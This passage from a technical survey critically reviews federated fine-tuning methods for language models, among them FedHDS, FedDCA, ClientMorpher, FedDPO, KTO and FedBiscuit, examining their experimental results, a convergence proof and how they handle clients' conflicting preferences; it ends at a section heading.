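Qin and colleagues tested FedHDS on two datasets. In Natural Instructions, each of 738 clients had a different task, and the test used 119 other tasks. In Dolly, they divided the data for seven kinds of task among 200 clients and used the eighth kind for the test. They divided Dolly in two ways and used models of 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, which made six settings. FedHDS improved Rouge-L on the unseen tasks by an average of 10.72% in relative terms over FedIT, while using less than 1.5% as many samples. Its average score was 32.9, compared with 29.9 for FedIT.

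Much of this gain comes from training less. With the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Instructions, FedIT scored 28.1 and FedHDS 32.3, but training on a random 2% of each client's examples scored 31.2. In the two Dolly settings with the smaller model, random samples achieved about half and two-thirds of FedHDS's improvement. FedIT's loss on the test tasks soon stopped falling while its training loss continued to fall, the usual sign of overfitting. A FedIT run with fewer local steps might have closed part of the gap. Finding a good size for the random samples took some trial and error, whereas FedHDS sets the size automatically.

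It's less clear that comparing clients with each other helps. When Qin and colleagues left out the server's selection, the average score fell by 1.2 points, but the clients then trained on three to ten times as many examples, so the cause could again be the amount of training. The clients' maps are also hard to compare, because positions on a t-SNE map have no fixed meaning and each client runs t-SNE separately. Two centres at the same spot on two clients' maps needn't represent similar instructions, so the server may be discarding centres more or less at random.

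The practical case for FedHDS is stronger. Its extra messages take only a few dozen bytes per round, and in the Natural Instructions run with the larger model, it cut the estimated total time from almost 14 days to 17 hours. However, it selects examples for variety, not quality, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, so it can pick a representative from a cluster of bad examples.

### Covering a field with public data

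Clients may also have too few examples to cover their own field. Wang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Cross-Client Domain Coverage for Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that coverage of the field matters more than how much the clients differ. To measure it, they turn each instruction into a vector, so that similar instructions have similar vectors. If $S$ is a reference set of instructions from the field and $C$ is the clients' combined training data from that field, the coverage is

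$$d(S,C)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max_{c\in C}\,\mathrm{sim}(s,c)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity of two vectors (the cosine of the angle between them). In words, each reference instruction gets a score for its closest match among the training examples, and coverage is the average. Suppose three reference instructions have closest matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, for a coverage of 0.7. Another copy of an existing training example adds nothing. A new example with a similarity of 0.7 to the third instruction raises the coverage to 0.8.

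Wang and colleagues varied how similar their clients' data were and found no steady trend in the scores. They also compared two ways of splitting the data. Higher coverage went with higher scores, but two splits per field are weak evidence for a general rule.

FedDCA increases coverage by adding examples from a public collection on the server. In the main experiments, each of 10 clients groups its 100 private instructions into 10 clusters and sends the server each cluster's average vector, or centre. The server then searches these 100 centres for the 10 that best cover the whole set. It starts with one from each client, then takes the chosen centres in turn and replaces each with whichever other centre raises coverage most, stopping when a replacement no longer helps. Finally, the server finds the 1,000 public instructions closest to each chosen centre, leaving out any that are nearly identical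 to it, and sends one batch to each client.

The most informative comparison is with Wang and colleagues' "direct retrieval", in which each client also gets 1,000 public instructions but the server searches for them separately for each client. All the trained models in this table started from Llama3-8B and used FedAvg, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Untrained | Private data only | Direct retrieval | FedDCA |
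|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (medicine) | 70.6 | 68.4 | 72.2 | 74.5 |
| FPB (finance) | 55.9 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| FiQA (finance) | 18.5 | 14.2 | 19.1 | 35.3 |
| TFNS (finance) | 59.2 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 73.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 23.3 | 47.5 | 50.9 | 52.5 |

FedDCA beat direct retrieval on every test, but by only 0.9 to 2.3 points on three of the five. The 16-point lead on FiQA is about six questions, because that test set had only 35. The gain of up to 29.19% reported in the abstract is the difference between FedDCA and the untrained model on GSM8K. Training on the clients' private data alone achieved 24 of those 29 points.

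Factors other than coverage also affect performance. Training on private data alone, with FedAvgM as the combining rule, gave higher scores on all three finance tests than direct retrieval with FedAvg, despite much lower coverage.

Still, one of the paper's additional experiments gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' idea that differences between clients can help. On the financial data, direct retrieval's FPB score rose from 64.4% when the clients' instructions were most alike to 67.2% when they were least alike, presumably because the server retrieved more varied public examples. FedDCA also improved, but by less, since it already selects for variety.

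FedDCA needs a suitable public collection, and the one used in this experiment included the datasets that the clients' private examples came from. About 91% of the training examples were public, so the experiment mostly tests how well private data can guide a search through public data. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues replaced the public financial sentiment data with other financial questions, and FedDCA still outperformed the alternatives. Clients also reveal more than in FedHDS. Each centre is a vector of 1,024 numbers, from which the server may be able to infer the client's field.

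### ClientMorpher: grouping clients by the experts they use

The server can average model updates only among clients with similar tasks, instead of changing the data. *MoE Router-Guided Clustering for Heterogeneous Federated Instruction Tuning* (Sharma, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models with a method called ClientMorpher. Many layers of such a model contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them.

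Before training, each client runs some of its data through the model and records what share of the router's selections goes to each expert. These shares form the client's profile. ClientMorpher-C groups clients with similar profiles. ClientMorpher-E first groups experts that the same clients use heavily, then assigns each client to the group of experts that handles most of its tokens. In both versions, FedAvg runs separately within each group of clients.

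There is some evidence that these profiles reflect the task. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) used routing alone to classify prompts as code, mathematics, story or factual with 92.5% accuracy, though with one model and only 80 prompts. But in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) show that routing follows the similarity of the model's internal vectors, which need not match human categories. They found that unrelated texts used almost the same experts in deeper layers. Unlike Avinash, ClientMorpher adds up counts across layers, which may also blur its profiles because expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next.

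Sharma and colleagues tested ClientMorpher on four kinds of Dolly task: classification, question answering from a given text, information extraction and summarisation. These are the average Rouge-L scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Split | Local training | FedAvg | ClientMorpher-C | ClientMorpher-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients, one task each | 0.4824 | 0.4927 | 0.4731 | 0.4986 |
| Eight clients, very uneven mixes | 0.4391 | 0.4960 | 0.4959 | 0.4929 |

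The table doesn't support their abstract's claim that routing-aware collaboration "consistently improves" on FedAvg and local training. ClientMorpher-E beat FedAvg by 0.006 with four clients and lost to it by 0.003 with eight. ClientMorpher-C did worse than local training with four clients. With eight, it did no better than FedAvg, and five of the clients would have done better with FedAvg. Liu and colleagues used the same four kinds of task and found local training slightly ahead of FedAvg, the reverse of the order here, so differences of this size probably mean little. In Liu and colleagues' method, each client trains a private copy of one expert and shares only the adapter for the model's attention layers. This method scored 43.1 out of 100, also a small gain over local training.

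A more basic limit of grouping is that a real client often has several kinds of task. A hospital might summarise notes, classify referrals and answer patients' questions, so no single group fits it. Salehi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the best single adapter for such a client is a weighted average of the best adapters for its tasks. If the ideal value of a parameter is 0 for summaries and 1 for classification, a client whose tasks are 30% classification and 70% summaries gets 0.3, which is not ideal for either task.

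FedSEE recovers a separate adapter for each task and chooses among them for every input. On six classification tasks with very uneven mixes, it reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for the best alternative. However, the server needs the number of tasks and some public examples labelled by task.

### Why these remedies need compatible clients

All of these methods assume that a good example from one client is at least harmless to the others. This is reasonable when the clients' fields differ, because covering more of one client's field doesn't make another client's answers wrong and may help everyone. If the shared model still falls short, the clients can change how they train it, add data or use several adapters.

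The same methods could do harm when clients' preferences conflict. The two phone users who chose opposite explanations of vaccines have almost identical texts, so a method that selects data by similarity might treat one user's choice as a duplicate and drop it. More coverage would add more questions on which they disagree, and grouping clients by routing profile would probably put them in the same group. To separate them, the server has to use data about which answers they chose, as FedBiscuit does when it groups clients.

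## FedDPO: training on preference pairs at each client

Preference pairs record which answers each client chose, and the simplest way to train on them is FedDPO, which Ye and colleagues built from DPO and FedAvg. Before the first round, every client receives the same instruction-tuned model and keeps it frozen as the reference. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current adapter.
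2. Each client draws a small batch of its own preference pairs. For every pair, it computes the log-probabilities of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other answer $y_l$, once with the adapter and once without it.
3. From these four numbers the client gets the pair's margin, $m = \beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)$, where $\rho(y)$ is again how many times as likely an answer is under the current model as under the reference.
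4. The client changes the adapter so that $y_w$ becomes more likely and $y_l$ less likely. Each pair's push is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.
5. The client repeats this with new batches, 10 in all in Ye and colleagues' experiments, and uploads its adapter.
6. The server averages the adapters, weighting each by the client's number of pairs.

For example, suppose the reference model gives a client's preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the other answer −44, while the current model gives them −40 and −45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, which scales this pair's gradient, has fallen from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.43.

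The reference model has to stay frozen. If the server replaced it with the latest model every round, all the margins would reset to zero, and training would limit how far the model moved within a round but not how far it drifted over many rounds. Freezing the reference also saves memory and computation, because a client can run it by switching the adapter off instead of loading a second model, and can store its outputs since they never change.

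Ye and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because of the extra rounds it needs and its instability. It would also require clients to generate and score new answers throughout training, whereas with DPO a client only computes the probabilities of answers it already has.

### Tests with five clients

Ye and colleagues tested FedDPO on two datasets. UltraFeedback has about 62,000 instructions, each with four responses from different language models, scored by GPT-4. They used the highest-scoring response as the preferred answer and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected answer. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, has about 161,000 pairs of answers that people compared for helpfulness or harmlessness.

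Five clients shared each dataset, and two of them took part in each of 100 rounds. Each training step used 32 preference pairs. The starting model was an "uncensored" chatbot with 7 billion parameters, which had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests, and the score here is the percentage that the model refused.

| Model | MT-Bench average after UltraFeedback | AdvBench refusals after HH-RLHF (%) | MT-Bench average after HH-RLHF |
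|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.050 | 15.58 | 4.050 |
| One client alone | 4.346 | 31.35 | 4.101 |
| FedAvg | 4.516 | 39.04 | 4.201 |
| FedProx | 4.463 | 19.23 | 4.119 |
| SCAFFOLD | 4.163 | 44.81 | 4.219 |
| FedAvgM | 4.388 | 42.88 | 4.220 |

FedAvg beat local training on every test that Ye and colleagues ran. The clearest gain was on AdvBench, where FedAvg's model refused 203 of the 520 requests, still fewer than half, and the local model refused 163. Other gains were tiny. On HHH, a test of harmlessness, FedAvg scored 75.86% and local training 74.14%, a difference of one question out of 58.

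The other combining rules were less reliable. Ye and colleagues write that all of them consistently beat local training on UltraFeedback, but SCAFFOLD's MT-Bench average was lower than the local model's. The FedProx model refused far fewer harmful requests than the local model, perhaps because FedProx's penalty for moving away from the server's model slows learning.

Some of FedAvg's advantage may also come from more training. Two clients trained in every round, so the federated run processed about 64,000 pairs, while a client training alone for 1,000 steps processed 32,000. On HH-RLHF, one client's share was about 32,000 pairs, so the local model didn't need to repeat any. A local run with twice the batch size would have been a fairer comparison.

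None of these experiments tests conflicting preferences between clients. Ye and colleagues split UltraFeedback at random, and GPT-4 supplied all the scores, so the five clients' data reflected effectively the same preferences. The HH-RLHF annotators surely disagreed about some answers, but a random split spreads their disagreements evenly over the clients. Ye and colleagues list clients with different values as an open problem and suggest grouping clients whose values are similar.

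### A few choices from each of 747 people

Clients with more than 12,000 pairs each don't resemble phone users. *FedLLM-Bench* comes closer, with preference data from 747 real users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question and choose between two chatbots' answers. Each user made at least five choices, and the average was 13.

The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model. DPO with FedAvg raised the average of two chat scores from 5.14 to 5.75 out of 10, and refusals on AdvBench from 9.4% to 16.2%. Training on a single user's choices raised them only to 5.37 and 11.0%, respectively. It's encouraging that the shared model improved with so little data from each person. Results elsewhere have been weaker, and FedDPO did poorly as a baseline in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

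These users probably have different tastes, but we can't tell from the data how often they would disagree, because each user asked different questions and judged different answers. *FedLLM-Bench* cites as evidence that users varied widely in how often they chose the longer answer. But each user made only 13 choices, so much of that variation could be chance. Even if every user had a 60% chance of choosing the longer answer each time, most users' rates would range from about 33% to 87%.

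### Jiang's convergence bound

*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026, ICML) gives the first mathematical analysis of FedDPO. Let $F_i(\theta)$ be client $i$'s DPO loss and $F(\theta)$ the average over all $N$ clients. Jiang analyzes how quickly FedDPO brings the gradient of $F$ close to zero. The gradient $\nabla F$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the steepness. A model where the gradient is exactly zero is a stationary point, where ordinary training on the average loss would stop.

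Jiang makes these main assumptions:

- **The policy is log-linear.** The probability of each choice the model makes is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features. Real language models learn their own features, so the analysis doesn't strictly cover them.
- **The gradient changes smoothly.** When the parameters move by some distance, each client's gradient changes by at most $L$ times that distance.
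- **Batches are noisy but unbiased.** The gradient from a small batch is right on average, with an expected squared error of at most $\zeta^2$.
- **Clients' gradients differ by a limited amount.** For any $\theta$, the gradient diversity satisfies

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\nabla F_i(\theta)-\nabla F(\theta)\rVert^2 \le \kappa^2$$

Jiang derives $L$ and $\zeta^2$ from the log-linear form instead of assuming they exist. The derivation also requires that choices far apart in an answer be nearly uncorrelated. Both constants grow in proportion to the length of the answer, so longer answers call for smaller training steps.

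If $S$ clients take part in each round and each takes $E$ local steps, the step size $\eta$ has to satisfy

$$0 < \eta \le \min\left\{\frac{1}{8LE},\ \frac{S}{16LNE}\right\}$$

Since $S$ can't exceed $N$, the limit is always $S/(16LNE)$. With OpenFedLLM's two clients out of five and 10 local steps, it equals $1/(400L)$. With 10 phones out of 1,000 and the same number of local steps, it falls to $1/(16{,}000L)$, which would make training very slow.

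After $R$ rounds, Jiang's bound on the average squared gradient is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=0}^{R-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla F(\theta^r)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2(F(\theta^0)-F^*)}{\eta ER}+\frac{8L\eta\zeta^2}{S}+16L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2+\frac{16L^2\eta^2E^2\zeta^2}{S}$$

where $F^*$ is the lowest value the average loss can approach. Each term has its own cause:

| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
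|---|---|---|
| $2(F(\theta^0)-F^*)/(\eta ER)$ | Distance of the starting loss from the lowest one | More rounds, more local steps, larger steps |
| $8L\eta\zeta^2/S$ | Noise from small batches | Smaller steps, more clients per round |
| $16L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2$ | Clients pulling in different directions | Smaller steps, fewer local steps |
| $16L^2\eta^2E^2\zeta^2/S$ | Batch noise that builds up during local training | Smaller steps, fewer local steps, more clients per round |

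Only the distance term contains $R$, so at a fixed step size, extra rounds eventually stop helping. Smaller steps lower the remaining error but slow early progress. Making $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{R}$ balances the two effects, and halving the bound then takes about four times as many rounds.

The proof has a gap in how it handles differences between clients. It first derives a bound containing $2\kappa^2$, which no choice of step size can reduce. Jiang then replaces this term with $16L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2$ plus batch noise, on the grounds that $\eta$ can be small. But the replacement must be at least as large as the original term for the upper bound to hold, and a small $\eta$ makes it smaller. Under the step-size condition, $16L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2$ is at most $\kappa^2/16$.

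The published bound may still be roughly right. If all clients take part and each takes a single step, FedAvg is ordinary training on the pooled data. Differences between clients then cause no extra error, so a permanent $2\kappa^2$ term is too pessimistic. But the proof as printed doesn't establish the smaller term.

A large $\kappa^2$ isn't evidence that clients disagree, although Jiang describes $\kappa^2$ as a measure of preference heterogeneity. A domain difference raises it too, since a cancer clinic and a children's hospital will produce different gradients even if they agree about every answer. Two random samples from the same dataset will also raise it if they are small enough.

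### Converging to a compromise

Even with a complete proof, a small gradient wouldn't mean that the model suits any particular client. An example that Jiang uses for another purpose shows why. Half of the clients have their lowest loss at one point and half at the opposite point. With a single parameter $x$, the two groups' losses could be

$$F_A(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2,\qquad F_B(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2$$

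The average is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2+\tfrac{1}{2}$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. The gradients there are −1 for group A and +1 for group B, so they cancel, and training has converged perfectly by Jiang's measure. But every client has a loss of 0.5 and could have reached zero by training alone.

With DPO, this can happen before training starts. If two clients hold the same pair with opposite labels, both margins are zero in the untrained model, so the clients' gradients cancel exactly. The average loss is then already at a stationary point, and FedDPO would learn nothing from either client. The bound concerns how well the server has minimised the average loss, but a client deciding whether to join needs to know how often the final model agrees with its own choices.

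Jiang built the example to prove a lower bound, a limit that no algorithm can beat. With $S$ clients per round and $E$ local steps, the bound puts the worst-case error at least of the order of $E\kappa^2/S$ or $\zeta/\sqrt{SR}$. The example itself shows that the $\kappa^2$ part is too strong. If all clients take part, FedAvg goes to $x = 0$ and the gradient vanishes. If one randomly chosen client takes 10 noiseless steps per round, the average squared gradient settles at about 0.05 with a step size of 0.01 and at about 0.005 with a step size of 0.001, so there is no fixed floor. The example supports a weaker conclusion, that at a given step size, differences between clients do more damage when fewer clients take part or each takes more local steps.

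In a follow-up paper, *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) drop the single shared model and give each client a private adapter. They acknowledge that the earlier analysis does not fit clients who have different preferences.

### What Jiang's experiments measured

Jiang also ran FedDPO on DistilGPT-2, which has about 82 million parameters, roughly 1% as many as the models in OpenFedLLM. Five clients had 120 preference pairs each and trained for 80 rounds. One set of pairs came from Reddit, where the answer with more upvotes counted as preferred, and the other from HH-RLHF.

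On the Reddit data, the final gradient measure fell from about 0.87 with one local step per round to 0.096 with three and 0.039 with six. It also fell from about 0.56 with one client per round to 0.29 with three and 0.10 with all five. Both trends fit the theory, but they mostly show that more training per round makes more progress in 80 rounds. Because the step size was only 0.0001, Jiang expects differences between clients to do almost no harm, so the experiments can't test that part of the bound.

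Phones go offline and come back with an old copy of the model, which can make training worse. When clients could start from a model up to two rounds old, the final gradient measure was about 0.70, compared with 0.30 when every client had the latest model. A delay of up to five rounds was hardly worse than one of up to two.

In all these runs, the clients held separate slices of one dataset. The slices may differ in topic, but nothing in the set-up gives the clients opposite preferences. Jiang also reports only gradients and training losses, so we can't tell whether training improved any client's answers.

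### KTO: learning from single ratings

FedDPO needs preference pairs, which many apps don't collect. An app that shows one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons gets a single rating, which DPO can't use. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for this kind of data, called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. It is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth.

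In KTO, the outcome is how much more likely an answer has become, $\log\rho(y)$. The reference point $z$ is the average KL divergence between the current model and the frozen reference, which measures how far the model has moved in general. If good and bad ratings have equal weight, the loss for one rated answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log\rho(y)-z)\big) & \text{if the client rated } y \text{ good}\\[4pt] 1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(z-\log\rho(y))\big) & \text{if the client rated } y \text{ bad}\end{cases}$$

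At the start, $\log\rho(y)$ and $z$ are both zero and the loss is 0.5. Suppose training makes a well-rated answer twice as likely, so $\log\rho(y)$ rises to 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z$ still near zero, the loss falls to 0.483. If $z$ has also risen to 0.69, the loss is back at 0.5, because the loss falls only when this answer's probability has grown by more than that of the answers the model now typically writes.

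KTO handles good and bad ratings separately, so it works well even when one kind is much more common, as *MR-Align* (2025) points out. This would help with phone users, some of whom only give a rating when they are annoyed. In Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues' own tests, KTO matched or outperformed methods that learn from pairs.

Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared KTO with DPO in federated training, using Alpaca-7B and the Chatbot Arena preference pairs from *FedLLM-Bench*. For KTO, they split each pair into one good and one bad example. In a second version of KTO, they also shuffled the examples among the clients, so the two halves of a pair usually ended up with different clients, and DPO can't run on data like that. JudgeLM-13B, an open model, scored the chat answers out of 10. The trained models' scores in the table are averages over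 the same seven combining rules that Ye and colleagues used.

| Training | MT-Bench, first turn | Vicuna questions | AdvBench refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 7.51 | 7.51 | 9.62 |
| DPO | 8.03 | 7.86 | 11.81 |
| KTO | 8.39 | 8.33 | 13.90 |
| KTO, shuffled examples | 8.25 | 8.31 | 14.73 |

KTO beat DPO in all 21 comparisons, one for each combination of aggregation rule and test, and in 20 with shuffled examples. With FedAvg, for instance, KTO scored 8.14 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.84 for DPO, and its model refused 15.77% of the harmful requests, compared with 12.50% for DPO's. This pattern is unlikely to be due to luck, even though all the comparisons share the same data and mostly the same judge.

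The size of KTO's advantage is less certain. In *FedLLM-Bench*, DPO with FedAvg reached 16.2% on AdvBench from the same data and starting model, better than KTO's 15.77%. The main known difference is that *FedLLM-Bench* compressed the starting model to 8 bits and Spadea and Seneviratne didn't. The two papers' DPO scores therefore differed by more than the KTO and DPO scores did in Spadea and Seneviratne's comparison. The chat scores are also uncertain. Among the seven aggregation rules, DPO with FedAvgM had the highest first-turn MT-Bench score in *FedLLM-Bench*, where GPT-4 was the judge, and the lowest when JudgeLM was the judge.

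Shuffling the examples mixes the users' choices together and makes the clients more alike, so the results with shuffled examples are weak evidence for Spadea and Seneviratne's view that KTO copes with heterogeneous data. The results do show that KTO can learn without pairs, which is useful in itself. A test with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be better, since an answer that lost a comparison isn't necessarily one the user would have rated as bad.

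KTO doesn't resolve preference conflicts either. If one client rates an answer good and another rates the same answer bad, their losses always add up to 1, so the ratings cancel and the model learns nothing from them. If seven out of ten clients like the answer, the total loss keeps falling as the answer becomes more likely relative to the reference point. Continued training therefore keeps moving the model toward the majority's preference, and the other three clients get an answer they dislike more and more often.

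## FedBis and FedBiscuit: learning a shared judge of answers

In FedDPO and federated KTO, each client trains the language model itself, usually on answers that some other model generated. In FedBis (short for "federated binary selector"), a method by Wu and colleagues, clients instead train only a judge that picks the better of two answers. The server's language model then generates new answers, the judge labels them, and the server trains the language model on the labels. FedBiscuit does the same with several judges, each trained by a different cluster of clients, and takes a majority vote.

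### How FedBis works

The selector is a small or medium-sized language model that can output only the letters A or B. Its prompt contains a question and two answers or, for summarisation, a forum post and two summaries. The prompt tells the model to pick the more precise and concise one. An early version of *On the Client Preference of LLM Fine-tuning in Federated Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used Llama2-7B as the selector. The published version also includes selectors with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

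Training goes as follows:

1. Each client turns every preference pair into two examples. One lists the preferred answer first, so the correct output is A, and the other lists it second, so the correct output is B. Otherwise the selector might learn to favour a position.
2. The clients train the selector's LoRA adapter with FedAvg, taking 30 local steps per round.
3. After the last round, the server takes a set of prompts of its own and has its language model write several answers to each. Four answers to a prompt make six pairs.
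4. The selector picks the better answer in every pair.
5. The server runs DPO on these labelled pairs. The clients take no part in this step.

The selector's loss is the one used for any classifier. If $p_\phi(\text{A} \mid x, y_1, y_2)$ is the probability that the selector with parameters $\phi$ outputs A when it sees $y_1$ first and $y_2$ second, a preference pair contributes

$$-\log p_\phi(\text{A} \mid x, y_w, y_l)\;-\;\log p_\phi(\text{B} \mid x, y_l, y_w)$$

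A selector that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other has a loss of 0.22 + 0.51, or 0.73.

### Why a selector costs clients less

A scalar reward model processes the question twice, once with each answer. Its loss depends on the difference between the two rewards, so the client must keep the intermediate results of both passes in memory until it has computed the gradient. A selector processes the question and both answers in a single pass. For a 300-token post and two 40-token summaries, a reward model processes 680 tokens per pair and a selector 380.

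Training on both orders takes 760 tokens, which eliminates the saving in computation. The client still saves memory because it can process the two orders at different times, and memory is often the tighter limit on a phone. Wu and colleagues explain the reasoning but measure neither saving.

Clients need fewer resources than in FedDPO because they never run the language model that writes the answers. In one experiment, clients trained a selector with 0.5 billion parameters, and the server used it to improve Gemma-2B, an open model from Google with over 2 billion. The company in the phone example could keep its main model on its own servers and send users only the judge. A small reward model would have the same advantage, though, so this is an argument for training judges in general.

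Unlike a reward model, which scores all answers on one scale, a selector can pick the first answer over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. DPO then trains on labels that partly cancel each other out.

### What FedBiscuit adds

Wu and colleagues used several selectors because clients with different preferences pull a single selector in different directions, and because a vote among several selectors may be harder to fool than one selector.

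FedBiscuit begins with a warm-up in which the server trains the selectors one after another, for 50 rounds each, with clients picked at random. The selectors all start from the same pretrained model but end up slightly different because different clients train each one. These differences are the starting point for the clusters.

The server then sends every selector to every client. Each client holds back some of its preference pairs as a validation set, measures each selector's average loss on them, and reports the losses. The server assigns the client to the selector with the lowest loss, and the client then trains only its cluster's selector. The server repeats the assignment every 50 rounds in the summarisation task and every 100 in question answering.

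This procedure can assign most of the clients to one selector and only a few to another, which then overfits to them. FedBiscuit therefore keeps the cluster sizes within one client of each other. It caps the largest cluster, moves each surplus client to the selector that gives it the next-lowest loss, and repeats until the clusters are balanced.

Reassignment adds substantial communication. With 53 clients and three selectors, each reassignment takes 159 adapter downloads, compared with 250 for the 50 rounds of ordinary training in between. It also reveals which clients have similar preferences, because the server sees each client's losses. For FedBis, Wu and colleagues suggest secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server see the combined adapter but no individual one. In FedBiscuit, this would not hide the losses.

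Once the selectors are trained, they all vote on each pair of answers written by the server's model, and the answer with more votes becomes the preferred one. The server then trains a single language model on these preferences. Kim and colleagues describe FedBiscuit as turning its selectors' judgments into "a single consensus".

### Nine clients and three votes

Suppose nine clients share a model, and whenever two answers differ in difficulty, six clients choose the plain one and three choose the technical one. With three selectors, each cluster has three clients. If the clusters match the groups, the six clients who prefer plain answers fill two clusters and the other three clients fill the third. Every selector then predicts its own clients' choices perfectly, and the selectors vote 2 to 1 for the plain answer on every contested pair. If the server's model writes 1,000 such pairs, all 1,000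 labels favour the plain answer, even though the minority has its own selector.

FedBis would do no better for these three clients. A single selector trained on everyone's choices would give the plain answer a probability of about two-thirds. Because the server keeps only the more likely letter, it would also label every pair in favour of the plain answer.

FedDPO would at least keep the minority's choices in the training data. If all nine clients held the same contested pairs, the average DPO loss would be lowest where $\sigma(m) = 2/3$, at a margin of 0.69 in favour of the plain answer. With unanimous labels, the loss instead keeps falling as the margin grows, so further training takes the model further from what the minority wants.

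When the groups are closer in size, the result can depend on how they are divided among the clusters. The table assumes that each selector learns its cluster's majority choice.

| Clients (plain, technical) | Three clusters (plain + technical) | Votes (plain, technical) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 | 3+0, 3+0, 0+3 | 2, 1 | Plain |
| 5, 4 | 3+0, 2+1, 0+3 | 2, 1 | Plain |
| 5, 4 | 3+0, 1+2, 1+2 | 1, 2 | Technical |

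In the last row, four clients outvote five, as can happen in an election with districts. The vote guarantees only that most selectors favour the winning answer, although Wu and colleagues describe it as the one most clients favour. Grouping by lowest loss makes this outcome less likely because it tends to put similar clients together, but the equal-size rule forces some mixing whenever the groups don't divide evenly.

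### Summarisation: a large gain, mostly without clusters

The summarisation experiment uses 92,858 comparisons that real people made between summaries of Reddit posts. Wu and colleagues treated each of the 53 labellers as a client, with between 1 and 12,985 comparisons each. Five clients took part in each of 500 rounds. The server had another 42,782 unlabelled posts, for which its own model wrote the summaries.

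To test the final model, Wu and colleagues used Auto-J, an open model trained to grade answers. The win rate is how often Auto-J preferred the model's summary to a reference summary, over about 6,550 posts. Gemma-2B had a win rate of 67.27% before any preference training, and FedDPO lowered it to 49.03%. The selector methods, which used Qwen-2 models as judges, gave these results:

| Method | Win rate with 0.5-billion selector (%) | Win rate with 1.5-billion selector (%) |
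|---|---|---|
| FedBis | 86.69 | 82.45 |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 78.45 | 80.18 |
| FedBiscuit, five selectors | 73.97 | 76.22 |

All six versions beat the raw model, and FedBis with the smaller selector gained 19 points. With this many test posts, chance in which ones were picked explains only about a point. But the clusters made the results worse, and five selectors did worse than three.

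Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the labellers largely agreed, because the researchers who collected the data had worked to bring them to a consensus. Grouping people by preference can't help if their preferences are the same. This explanation is reasonable, although Kim and colleagues treat the same dataset as showing genuine disagreement.

A simpler cause, less training for each selector, probably also contributed. Five clients in each of 500 rounds makes 2,500 turns of local training. In FedBis, all of them go to one selector. If the warm-up counts towards the 500 rounds, as it did in the early version of the paper, three selectors get about 830 turns each and five get 500 each. With both sizes of judge, the win rates fall as the number of selectors rises. To separate the two explanations, one could give every selector as many turns as the FedBis selector had, or assign the clients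 to clusters at random.

The early version reported the opposite result. With Llama2-7B as both the selector and the summarizer, FedBiscuit had a win rate of 80.65%, compared with 71.35% for FedBis and 78.89% for a selector trained on all the data in one place. These are each method's best scores at any point in the 500 rounds, which biases all three upward. The starting model's win rate was only 29.71%, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the published version. Still, the labellers came from the same dataset both times, so the benefit of clustering evidently depends on more than whether they disagree.

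### Why did FedDPO do so badly?

Wu and colleagues attribute FedDPO's fall on Gemma-2B, from 67.27% to 49.03%, to the answers in the clients' data, which are unlike those the model would write. DPO then adjusts the probabilities of text that the model would rarely produce, which doesn't ensure that its usual answers improve. FedBis trains the model on its own answers, so the labels apply directly to the kind of text it writes.

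This mechanism is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. According to the paper's text, all the baselines fell by at least 20%, but its table shows FedDPO at 77.02% with Llama2-7B, slightly above the raw model's 76.79%. The clients' summaries were the same in both cases. Ye and colleagues also trained on answers from other models, and FedDPO improved the chat scores in their experiments.

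Some of the gap may come from the length limit. Wu and colleagues capped summaries at 80 tokens, and in a sample from Gemma-2B, the raw model's summary and FedDPO's both stop mid-sentence, while the FedBis and FedBiscuit summaries of the same post are complete. A selector will presumably prefer a complete summary to a truncated one, and DPO then trains the model to finish within the limit. That is a real improvement, but any competent judge could have produced it without knowing these particular clients' preferences.

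In the same sample, FedBiscuit's summary adds a detail that isn't in the post. The post describes a teenager who changes a light bulb for an old man and gets a 50p coin in return. The summary says this brought a smile to the old man's face. One example proves little, but a judge that rewards fuller summaries could encourage invented details.

### Question answering: small gains

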